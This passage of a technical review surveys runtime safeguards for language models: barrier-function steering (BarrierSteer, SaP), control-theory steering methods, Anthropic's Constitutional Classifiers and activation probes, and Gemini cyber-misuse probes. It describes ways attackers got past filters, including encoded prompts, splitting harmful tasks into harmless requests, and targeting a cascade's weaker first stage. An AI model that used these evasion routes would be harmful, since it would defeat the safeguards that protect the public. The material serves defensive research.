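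An ordinary classifier could also separate the two groups, but it may guide corrections poorly. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* points out that the standard training objective for classifiers saturates once the classifier is confident. The gradient then gives little information about which way to move. A barrier's score is unbounded, so it can keep a useful slope far from the boundary.

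### One correction, worked through

At each token, the system compares the new hidden state h_t with the previous one. Their difference, u_0 = h_t − h_{t−1}, is the model's natural movement. If every barrier is zero or positive, the system leaves the state alone. Otherwise, it finds the movement closest to u_0 that satisfies the barrier condition at h_t, and replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. For a single barrier, the answer is

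u = u_0 + ∇b · max(0, −(∇b·u_0 + αb)) / |∇b|².

For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 0), b is −0.5, α is 0.1 and the natural movement is (−0.2, 0.3). Then ∇b·u_0 + αb = −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25, which breaks the condition by 0.25. The system adds 0.25 along the gradient, so the corrected movement is (0.05, 0.3). The second number stays the same because it doesn't affect b.

The corrected state is still unsafe. At the previous token, b was −0.3. If the barrier is linear, the corrected movement raises b by 0.05 to −0.25, which is better than −0.5 but still negative.

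For any linear barrier, the corrected score equals the previous token's score plus α times the size of the new violation. BarrierSteer should therefore work best when a safe answer suddenly turns harmful. If the previous score in the example had been 0.4, the correction would have raised the new score to 0.45. An answer that is unsafe from the start recovers slowly. In the original example, the corrected score would need five more tokens to reach zero if each new state scored −0.5 before correction. The system also makes no correction when an unsafe state is already moving towards safety fast enough. With a natural movement of (0.3, 0.3), the example's state would stay at −0.5.

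### Merging several barriers

With several barriers, the system would have to satisfy several conditions at once, which takes longer to solve. BarrierSteer's default version merges them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln( e^(−κ·b_1(h)) + … + e^(−κ·b_K(h)) ).

B is a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of the barriers, so if B is zero or positive, every barrier is too. B gets closer to that minimum as the constant κ increases. For barriers of 0.5 and −0.2, B is about −0.60 when κ = 1 and −0.20 when κ = 10.

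Tran and colleagues tested merging by training 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm in the WildGuardMix collection. Without a safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the test prompts. That fell to an average of 4.74% with a single barrier and to 0.86% with all 14 merged. They present this as evidence that operators can train barriers separately and combine them as needed.

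The settings suggest another explanation for the 0.86% result. It used κ = 0.01, which with 14 barriers puts B at least ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below their average. Training doesn't push safe states to score much above zero, so B was probably far below zero even when only one barrier was slightly negative, and the system would have made an enormous correction. With κ = 50, which follows the true minimum closely, 7.59% of answers were harmful, more than with a typical single barrier. The test also used α = 1, and in another experiment the same model with BarrierSteer and that α refused 77% of harmless prompts. The results for merged barriers don't include refusals or answer quality, so some of the improvement may come from useless replies.

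### What the theorem proves

The theorem states that the corrected movement satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0. Under the assumed dynamics, a state in the region where B is zero or positive then stays there, and the violation of a state outside it falls to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. For α = 0.1 this factor is about 0.905, so a score of −0.5 should rise to −0.452 or higher after one step.

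The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth, which the design ensures. It also assumes that the hidden state can be pushed in any direction and moves over one token as the correction prescribes, which is only a local approximation. The proof treats the state as moving continuously from its current position, while the software makes a single jump from the previous state. In the linear example, a natural movement of (0.02, 0.3) would leave the corrected state at −0.47, slightly short of the theorem's guarantee.

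The remaining assumption, that the barriers match what people mean by harm, matters most for safety. The theorem holds for whatever region the barriers have learned, even if a barrier returns 1 for every state and so never corrects anything. It rules out harmful text only if every state that leads to such text has a negative score, and no finite set of examples can establish this.

Even an accurate barrier wouldn't determine what the model writes, because in Qwen2-1.5B the corrected activations pass through eight more layers before the model samples a token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee and that a single correction is not certain to reach the safe region.

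The correction may also make the barriers less reliable. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions it describes as practical, that steering almost always produces hidden states that no prompt could produce. BarrierSteer's barriers were trained on states the model reached without steering, so after a correction they may have to score states unlike any in their training data.

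### SaP and its flat boundaries

BarrierSteer's closest predecessor is SaP (Safety Polytope), which Chen, As and Krause (2025) developed in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. A polytope is a shape with flat sides. SaP passes the hidden state through one layer of ReLU units to get features f, and counts the state as safe if φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for every side k. If the state breaks a constraint, SaP uses gradient descent at each token to search for a nearby state that satisfies them all.

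In its original tests, SaP lowered attack success on Ministral-8B from 55.77% to 3.25%, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed. However, Chen, As and Krause observed that Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack. An incoherent answer counts as a failed attack, and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss the problem. They also tried an ordinary neural classifier in place of the polytope. It detected unsafe states on Ministral more accurately (92.90% compared with 90.82%) but was less effective for steering, possibly because of saturated gradients.

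It is unclear whether curved boundaries are necessary. When Tran and colleagues replaced their neural barriers with linear ones in the WildGuardMix test, harmful answers rose from 0.86% to 2.89%. But *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) found that two flat boundaries per category worked best for 12 of 14 kinds of harm on Qwen3.5-9B, once a sparse autoencoder had converted the hidden states into more separate features. Accuracy was mostly between 95% and 99%. The paper tested only classification, and SaP's results show that a better detector may be worse at steering.

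### Steering, retraining and prompting compared

Tran and colleagues used the same HarmBench data for all the trained defences and tested them on 80 held-out requests. Self-Reminder, a prompt defence, adds instructions to answer responsibly. Activation addition adds a fixed direction, directional ablation removes one, and ReFT-r1 learns its direction by training. Each cell below gives the average success rate of nine standard attacks, then the success rate of an adaptive attack, which searches for a working prompt while the defence is switched on.

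| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.50% / 70% | 51.19% / 74% | 6.06% / 72% | 23.89% / 62% |
| Self-Reminder | 12.89% / 66% | 20.25% / 74% | 3.22% / 2% | 9.08% / 40% |
| Circuit breakers | 9.91% / 56% | 30.19% / 66% | 6.70% / 68% | 23.88% / 49.3% |
| Activation addition | 19.00% / 62% | 51.31% / 78% | 6.47% / 70% | 19.14% / 58% |
| Directional ablation | 13.61% / 32% | 51.78% / 80% | 3.19% / 80% | 16.97% / 60% |
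| ReFT-r1 | 12.30% / 65.3% | 37.56% / 68% | 3.43% / 36% | 4.17% / 48.7% |
| SaP | 8.00% / 67.3% | 23.91% / 70% | 6.88% / 76% | 5.35% / 63.3% |
| BarrierSteer | 0% / 53% | 0.83% / 19.6% | 1.28% / 1.6% | 0.66% / 24.8% |

BarrierSteer did best against the standard attacks on all four models, and against the adaptive attack on three of them. Choosing when to act explains only part of its advantage. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same barriers to switch two other methods on and off, and the standard attacks still succeeded 18.17% of the time with activation addition and 12.50% with directional ablation.

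The near-zero figures are easier to achieve than they look. The 80 requests were new, but the training data came from the same nine kinds of attack. The same classifier also labelled the training answers and judged the results, so any harm it misses would be missing from both the barriers and the score. The adaptive attack is the more informative test because it wasn't used in training. It still isn't the strongest possible attack, because it doesn't also exploit the steering itself. Tran and colleagues leave such attacks for future work.

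On Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. This was the lowest rate across the seven values of α tested. At the other six, the rate was 64–73%, close to the undefended model's 70%, so BarrierSteer may do little against this attack on Gemma. The paper lists α = 0.01 as the setting for the main comparison, but the results there for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61.3% of the time on Ministral, compared with 19.6% in the main comparison.

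The comparison with retraining depends on how well the circuit breakers were trained. In Tran and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers didn't change the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen and slightly raised it on Llama 2, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported large reductions on Mistral and Llama 3. Tran and colleagues trained theirs on only 320 harmful requests and applied the loss at one layer instead of two. The results show that BarrierSteer made better use of this small dataset, but not that it would beat the best circuit breaker a developer could train.

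Self-Reminder was almost as good as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack on Llama 2, which succeeded 2% of the time with Self-Reminder and 1.6% with BarrierSteer. But Self-Reminder made the model refuse 68% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 41.6% without a defence and 43.4% with BarrierSteer. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 20.92% to 9.55%. On Ministral it had no effect on the adaptive attack.

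### Speed, refusals and lost accuracy

BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 190.67 milliseconds for SaP. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to SaP's gradient descent, but SaP still took 139.97 milliseconds with one gradient descent step instead of 100, so most of its delay must come from something else. Over a full set of replies, BarrierSteer increased running time by 12%, from 35.27 to 39.44 seconds, while SaP nearly tripled it.

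Preparing BarrierSteer takes about as long as retraining at this scale. Recording the hidden states took between 15 minutes and an hour, depending on the model, and training the barriers took at most ten minutes more. Training a circuit breaker took less than an hour.

A larger α makes the correction stronger and usually lowers attack success, but it can also make the model much less useful:

| α | Ministral: adaptive attack success | Ministral: harmless prompts refused | Ministral: GSM8K accuracy | Qwen: adaptive attack success | Qwen: harmless prompts refused | Qwen: GSM8K accuracy |
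|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74% | 20.4% | 64.22% | 62% | 27.6% | 24.94% |
| 0.001 | 74.4% | 15.8% | 64.58% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 13.03% |
| 0.01 | 61.3% | 15.5% | 53.02% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 12.95% |
| 0.1 | 19.6% | 21.0% | 62.55% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 12.36% |
| 0.2 | 11.3% | 68.3% | 10.29% | 4.7% | 66.5% | 11.37% |
| 1.0 | 7.3% | 57.9% | 5.79% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 7.25% |

The usable range of α is narrow and differs between models. On Ministral, α = 0.1 works well, but doubling it more than triples refusals and destroys most of the model's ability to solve math problems. On Qwen, α = 0.1 already makes the model refuse most harmless prompts. An operator would have to find the right value for each model.

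The paper's general claim that BarrierSteer preserves utility does not hold for Qwen on mathematics. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about half, from 24.94% to 12.95%, at the setting used in the main comparison, and almost as far at the weakest setting. SaP, activation addition and directional ablation also scored between 12.4% and 13.2%, while ReFT-r1 scored 22.92% and circuit breakers 26.71%. The first three change the hidden state in quite different ways, so their similar scores suggest a shared cause, perhaps in the software that applies the corrections.

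### Whether other control methods prove more

Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 apply control theory to language models. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), a learned function V estimates whether the current state will lead to an unsafe continuation. If V falls to a threshold or below, the system samples small changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest V. This method looks further ahead than BarrierSteer, but even the best sampled change may leave V below the threshold.

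Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) showed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that popular steering methods act like a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error. They added terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, as in a standard industrial controller, and linked the result to classical stability guarantees, which concern how the error in the activations behaves. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this controller computes its control signals beforehand and so doesn't really respond to the current run.

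Their own method plans corrections across layers, much like closed-loop control of image classifiers. It approximates each layer by a matrix and calculates in advance how a correction will spread through later layers. As the model runs, the method adjusts the strength of a chosen feature, such as toxicity, towards a target. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the rate of toxic continuations of ordinary prompts from 5.14% to 0.12% without lowering the model's MMLU score.

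Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the feature can deviate from its target. The limit depends on how strongly each layer curves, which they estimated as the largest value observed in sampled runs. The bound held in the ten runs they checked, but an unusual prompt could produce stronger curvature than they estimated, and the bound might then fail. Like BarrierSteer's theorem, the proof covers a number inside the model and doesn't establish whether that number tracks harm.

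According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), a method called LiSeCo guarantees that a correction moves the activation into a region defined in advance. This is easy to ensure when the boundary is flat. In the example above, adding 0.5 along the gradient would bring b from −0.5 to exactly zero. For a single step, this guarantee is stronger than BarrierSteer's, but like BarrierSteer's, it depends on where the boundary lies. The survey concludes that control with enforceable hard constraints "remains largely unrealized".

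None of these methods guarantees that a conversation stays safe from one message to the next, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* makes the same criticism of current content classifiers. NBF-LLM, which *TRACE* describes, tries to fill this gap with a barrier over the whole dialogue, blocking messages that it predicts will push the conversation into an unsafe region. It was trained on attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose activations are not public, so it filters text, and the quality of its predictions is limited by those examples.

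The strongest proof is by Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They keep equations for a transformer's attention and feed-forward parts, which BarrierSteer replaces with a simple push. They also keep the state at a positive distance from the boundary. If c is the remaining clearance and ε the required margin, one version of their controller uses the penalty

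V = ln( c / (c − ε) ),

which grows without limit as c approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.7 at a clearance of 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. From a suitable starting state, the clearance never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower.

The controller needs a smooth toxicity classifier, so an operator may have to train a smooth approximation of the real one. The proof also allows for error in this approximation. If the two classifiers never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. The operator would still have to prove that the difference stays within 0.03 for every state the model could reach.

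However, the theorem applies to an idealised transformer in which tokens change continuously instead of layer by layer. This model leaves out causal masking (which stops a token from drawing on later ones), rounding errors and the random choice of each token. The theorem also assumes that the controller can change the first token's embedding continuously and by any amount. Singh and colleagues therefore describe their guarantees as statements about this model and its toxicity score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". They tested the controller in simulations on a small transformer.

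## From input filters to activation probes in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains classifiers to recognise harmful exchanges with its Claude models, then pays outsiders to get past them. These safeguards have no theorem like BarrierSteer's. The first system, published in January 2025, checked only text. The second, published in January 2026, added a probe that reads Claude's activations. The two systems allow a fairly direct comparison between text filters and an activation-level safeguard on commercial models.

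Both systems target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. These matter most when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row, as in making a chemical or biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simple example in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

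### An input filter trained on written rules

The first system places two additional language models around Claude. One is an input filter that scores the prompt, and the other is an output filter that scores the reply. Developers train them as follows:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
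2. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category on the list.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. Another model invents new attacks.
4. The developers fine-tune the two filters on the labelled examples, together with harmless text from other sources.

The permitted categories are meant to limit over-refusal, since a filter trained only on restricted categories might block anything that mentions chemistry. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers edit the list of categories and generate new examples.

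The input filter predicts a label for the whole prompt, and is also trained to block prompts that try to set up an encoded reply. After each token of the reply, the output filter estimates the probability that the finished text will be harmful, and stops the reply if that probability passes a threshold. This lets users read a reply while Claude is still writing it.

Sharma and colleagues measured each part's contribution on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. This figure is probably low because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. Retraining the model for safety lowered the rate only to about 14%, whereas adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding both filters lowered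 it to 0.5%. In earlier trials, fine-tuning on successful attacks failed to generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

The red-teaming programme drew 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. An improved version, trained to block content about chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude without the filters. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

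### Changing the prompt instead of blocking it

Input sanitisation is another way to handle a suspicious prompt. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. This works best against attacks such as GCG, which append a string of odd-looking text that often stops working when a few characters change. If the random changes have an 80% chance of breaking the attack in each copy, the attack fails in most of five copies about 94% of the time. The proof behind the method assumes that changing a certain number of characters is enough to break the attack. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may survive, because language models can usually process misspelled text.

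Erasing tokens can give a firmer guarantee. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognises a harmful request P and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to hide it, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the attacker appended.

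This certificate holds against adaptive attacks, but it doesn't help if the filter misses P itself, or if the attacker rewords P instead of adding to it. It also requires 21 runs of the filter for each prompt, and each run could raise a false alarm. Covering insertions anywhere in the prompt takes much more computation. For three added tokens in a prompt of 50, the system would need to check more than 20,000 versions.

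Constitutional Classifiers rely on a filter that has learned to recognize many wordings of the same request. They don't alter the prompt, and they offer no provable guarantee of robustness.

### Harm that neither half shows

An output filter that reads only the reply must give the same text the same score whatever the prompt was, but the same text can be harmless after one prompt and harmful after another. If the prompt has established that "food flavourings" stands for certain chemicals, a reply about food flavourings may contain dangerous instructions. The filter must then either miss this reply or block innocent ones with the same wording, however it is trained.

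A filter that reads only the prompt has a similar problem. A user can scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, and the dangerous meaning may appear only when the model puts them together in its reply.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the first system in both ways. Such attacks usually make the model less capable, since it has to work out a puzzle as well as answer a question. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

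Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the existing input filter worked well when the researchers gave it the reply too. But replacing the smaller output filter with this larger classifier increased the safeguard's compute use by 50%.

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange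 classifier, although newer classifiers and software improvements contributed much of the reduction.

### Training a probe on unfinished replies

Most of the remaining cost came from running a separate model on every exchange just to decide which ones deserved a closer look. A probe can make that decision using activations that Claude has already computed. At token t, the software joins the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and calculates a score, or logit,

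z_t = w·ψ_t + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into an estimated probability of harm. A positive score means a probability above 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so the researchers averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 12 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3 and there is no alarm. If all sixteen score 2, the average is higher, at 2. In operation, the software uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, z̄_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·z̄_{t−1}, so that it has to store only one number between tokens.

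The labels were a harder problem because each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent words. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those words a low score in the harmful exchange, which would push its estimated probability of harm towards 50% before anything harmful had happened.

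Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the loss at each token:

L = Σ_t w_t·ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ).

Here w_t is the weight on token t, ℓ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The example below shows the effect for three positions in an exchange.

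| Position | Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | −1 | 0.047 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Late | 2 | 0.947 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary average | | | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.20 | 2.03 |

Low scores at the start of a harmful exchange add almost nothing to the probe's loss if it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, a single high score dominates the loss. This suits a system that stops a reply at the first alarm, since a false alarm at any token would cut off a harmless answer.

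The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they hadn't used in training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and the rate rose when it read fewer. Removing either the averaging or the weighting also made the results worse. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the main one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which matters to chemists and biologists. The attackers had been working against other safeguards, so their attacks were not adapted to the probe.

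### What a probe costs

For each activation it reads, a probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues work through the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The cost per token is

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations,

or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters also does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which comes to 8 billion operations per token. The probe is about 21,000 times cheaper. Even if the guarded model had twice as many layers and each were twice as wide, the probe would need only about 1.5 million operations.

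The probe saves computation only when the guarded model is already running, because running a large model just to obtain its activations would save nothing. Training a new probe for each version of the model takes little work. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 needed only about a quarter of the available training examples, and adding more didn't improve it.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors to recognise prompts about biological weapons, looking for the best compromise between computation and accuracy. Their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better, roughly matching a separate classifier that needed 25%. The copy adds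 only one layer of computation and leaves the model that answers users unchanged. The researchers judged that training the main model itself to classify or resist attacks would risk side effects, complicate an already complex training process and make weaknesses harder to patch.

### Two detectors with different blind spots

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange as Claude writes. When its score passes a low threshold, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores:

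z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

For example, suppose the system blocks any reply with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2 and the system stops the reply. If the classifier gives −5 instead, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6 and the reply continues, because the classifier's score is negative enough to outweigh the probe's.

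Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 5% do. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier differed more than those of two classifiers. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also reduced successful attacks more than averaging the two classifiers did, although one of those classifiers takes far more compute to run than the probe.

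The likely reason is that the two detectors use different evidence. The Haiku classifier has to interpret the text by itself, and it may fail to decode a disguised request that the larger model can interpret. The probe uses the activations of the model that is answering. If Claude has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, its activations should contain some trace of that meaning. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, whereas the classifier can process the text through many layers. The training data can't explain the difference, because the probe learned partly from labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier.

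Anthropic also argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. This is plausible when an attacker can only send prompts, but less plausible for models with public weights, where researchers have found harmful answers whose activations a probe classifies as harmless.

The cascade limits the benefit of having two detectors, because an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would easily have detected it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that attackers might concentrate on the weaker first stage for this reason. A lower threshold reduces the risk but requires running the classifier more often.

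### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack four successive systems by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
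|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The final system sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because the probe adds almost no computation, the total is 0.055 in the units used above, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. The measured figures fell by the same factor. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for a model like Claude Opus 4.

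The researchers measured refusals by running the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, it would send about 55,000 to the classifier and refuse about 500, so roughly 99% of the exchanges flagged by the probe passed the second check. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. Much of that drop came before the probe was added, since the rebuilt version of the first system in the table refused only 0.073%. The two systems between that version and the final one both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

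The evidence on robustness is more limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None found an attack that got all eight questions answered at half the usual detail. But one more vulnerability would have raised the rate to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, higher than for either of the two systems before it. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the last received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break and the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the last system.

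The four systems also differed in ways other than the probe. They guarded three different Claude models, and their classifiers came from different models too. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking criteria. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement. A count per thousand attempts also depends on who the attackers are. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools, although participants in the programme had found none.

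These results cover only weapons questions. They don't show how well a probe would work for fraud or self-harm, where harmful and harmless requests may be harder to separate.

### Why the system stops the reply

The probe's weight vector w is a direction in Claude's activations, so Anthropic could in principle steer against it, but the published system only stops the reply. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss steering as an alternative, but several features of the design favour stopping.

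The final decision depends partly on a classifier that reads text, and its score gives no information about how Claude's activations should change. Changing activations along a direction that works well for detection may also have little effect on what the model writes, as *Ghost Hunt* found with backdoors. Even if a correction succeeded, the probe would then be scoring activations unlike those in its training data, as BarrierSteer's barriers do. A detector is also easier to test than a correction, which has to change answers before anyone can judge them. Anthropic can run a detector on real conversations and count the alarms without changing any answers.

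Stopping also suits this kind of harm. When someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the system has no need to continue the answer, and refusing 500 exchanges in a million causes users little inconvenience. But the system can't take back text it has already shown. In the 2025 programme, after the output filter had correctly raised an alarm, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, and one of them appeared to have found a universal jailbreak as a result.

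Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could use the classifier's signal to influence which words the model generates. That would bring the system closer to runtime correction.

### Claude's safeguards in 2026

Anthropic has since used the same two-stage design against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. Whether the conversation is blocked then depends on both the probe's verdict and a separate language model. If it is blocked, the user on most interfaces gets a reply from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal, so a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer but still leaves the user with one.

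Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has checked. If Anthropic had trained the restrictions into the weights, it would have needed two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in November.

Anthropic has also revised its safeguards between model releases. Fable 5 returned from a suspension in the summer of 2026 with a new classifier. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a variation designed to evade it. Anthropic's *Improving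 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. This suggests that the earlier setting had caught many harmless questions, so the low refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 evidently doesn't carry over to every model and field.

Tests of Fable 5.1 also showed that an exchange classifier has no access to what a user does outside the conversation. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known cyberattacks. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete, working attack from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, the testers divided a task into requests that were each harmless and permitted, without telling the model what they were for. In four of those sessions, they obtained a working attack by having a less capable model supply the crucial steps. Anthropic expects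 that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. If the stronger model's contribution became essential, however, improving the probe or the classifier would not be enough as long as each processed one conversation at a time. The operator would have to connect requests across conversations, and would still not see what the user did with another company's model.

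## Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini and for reward hacking in agents

Anthropic's probe scores an exchange while Claude is writing its reply. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a narrower task, deciding from the prompt alone whether a user wants Gemini's help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to protect one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. They trained probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Existing probe designs caught most attacks in short prompts like those in the training data, but some missed nearly all attacks in long prompts.

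### One harmful request in a million tokens

A Gemini prompt can hold about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. The researchers made long test prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. Training the probes on prompts this long was possible but 22 times as expensive, because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out. The researchers therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

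The difficulty is combining many token scores into one score for the prompt. A basic linear probe averages them. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 5 and the other 999 score −1, the average is (5 − 999)/1,000 = −0.994, so a probe that flags scores above zero does not flag the prompt. Taking the maximum instead gives 5, however much harmless text surrounds that token.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most. A small neural network first turns the activations at token j into a vector y_j, and the probe then computes

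score = Σ_j a_j·(v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j, where a_j = e^(q·y_j).

Training sets the vector q, which determines each token's weight, and the vector v, which determines its score. (Most attention probes have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.) If the harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token, it holds half the total weight, and the prompt's score rises to about 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same token would hold only 0.1% of the weight, and the score would fall to −0.993.

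MultiMax, one of the new designs, takes the highest token score in each head instead:

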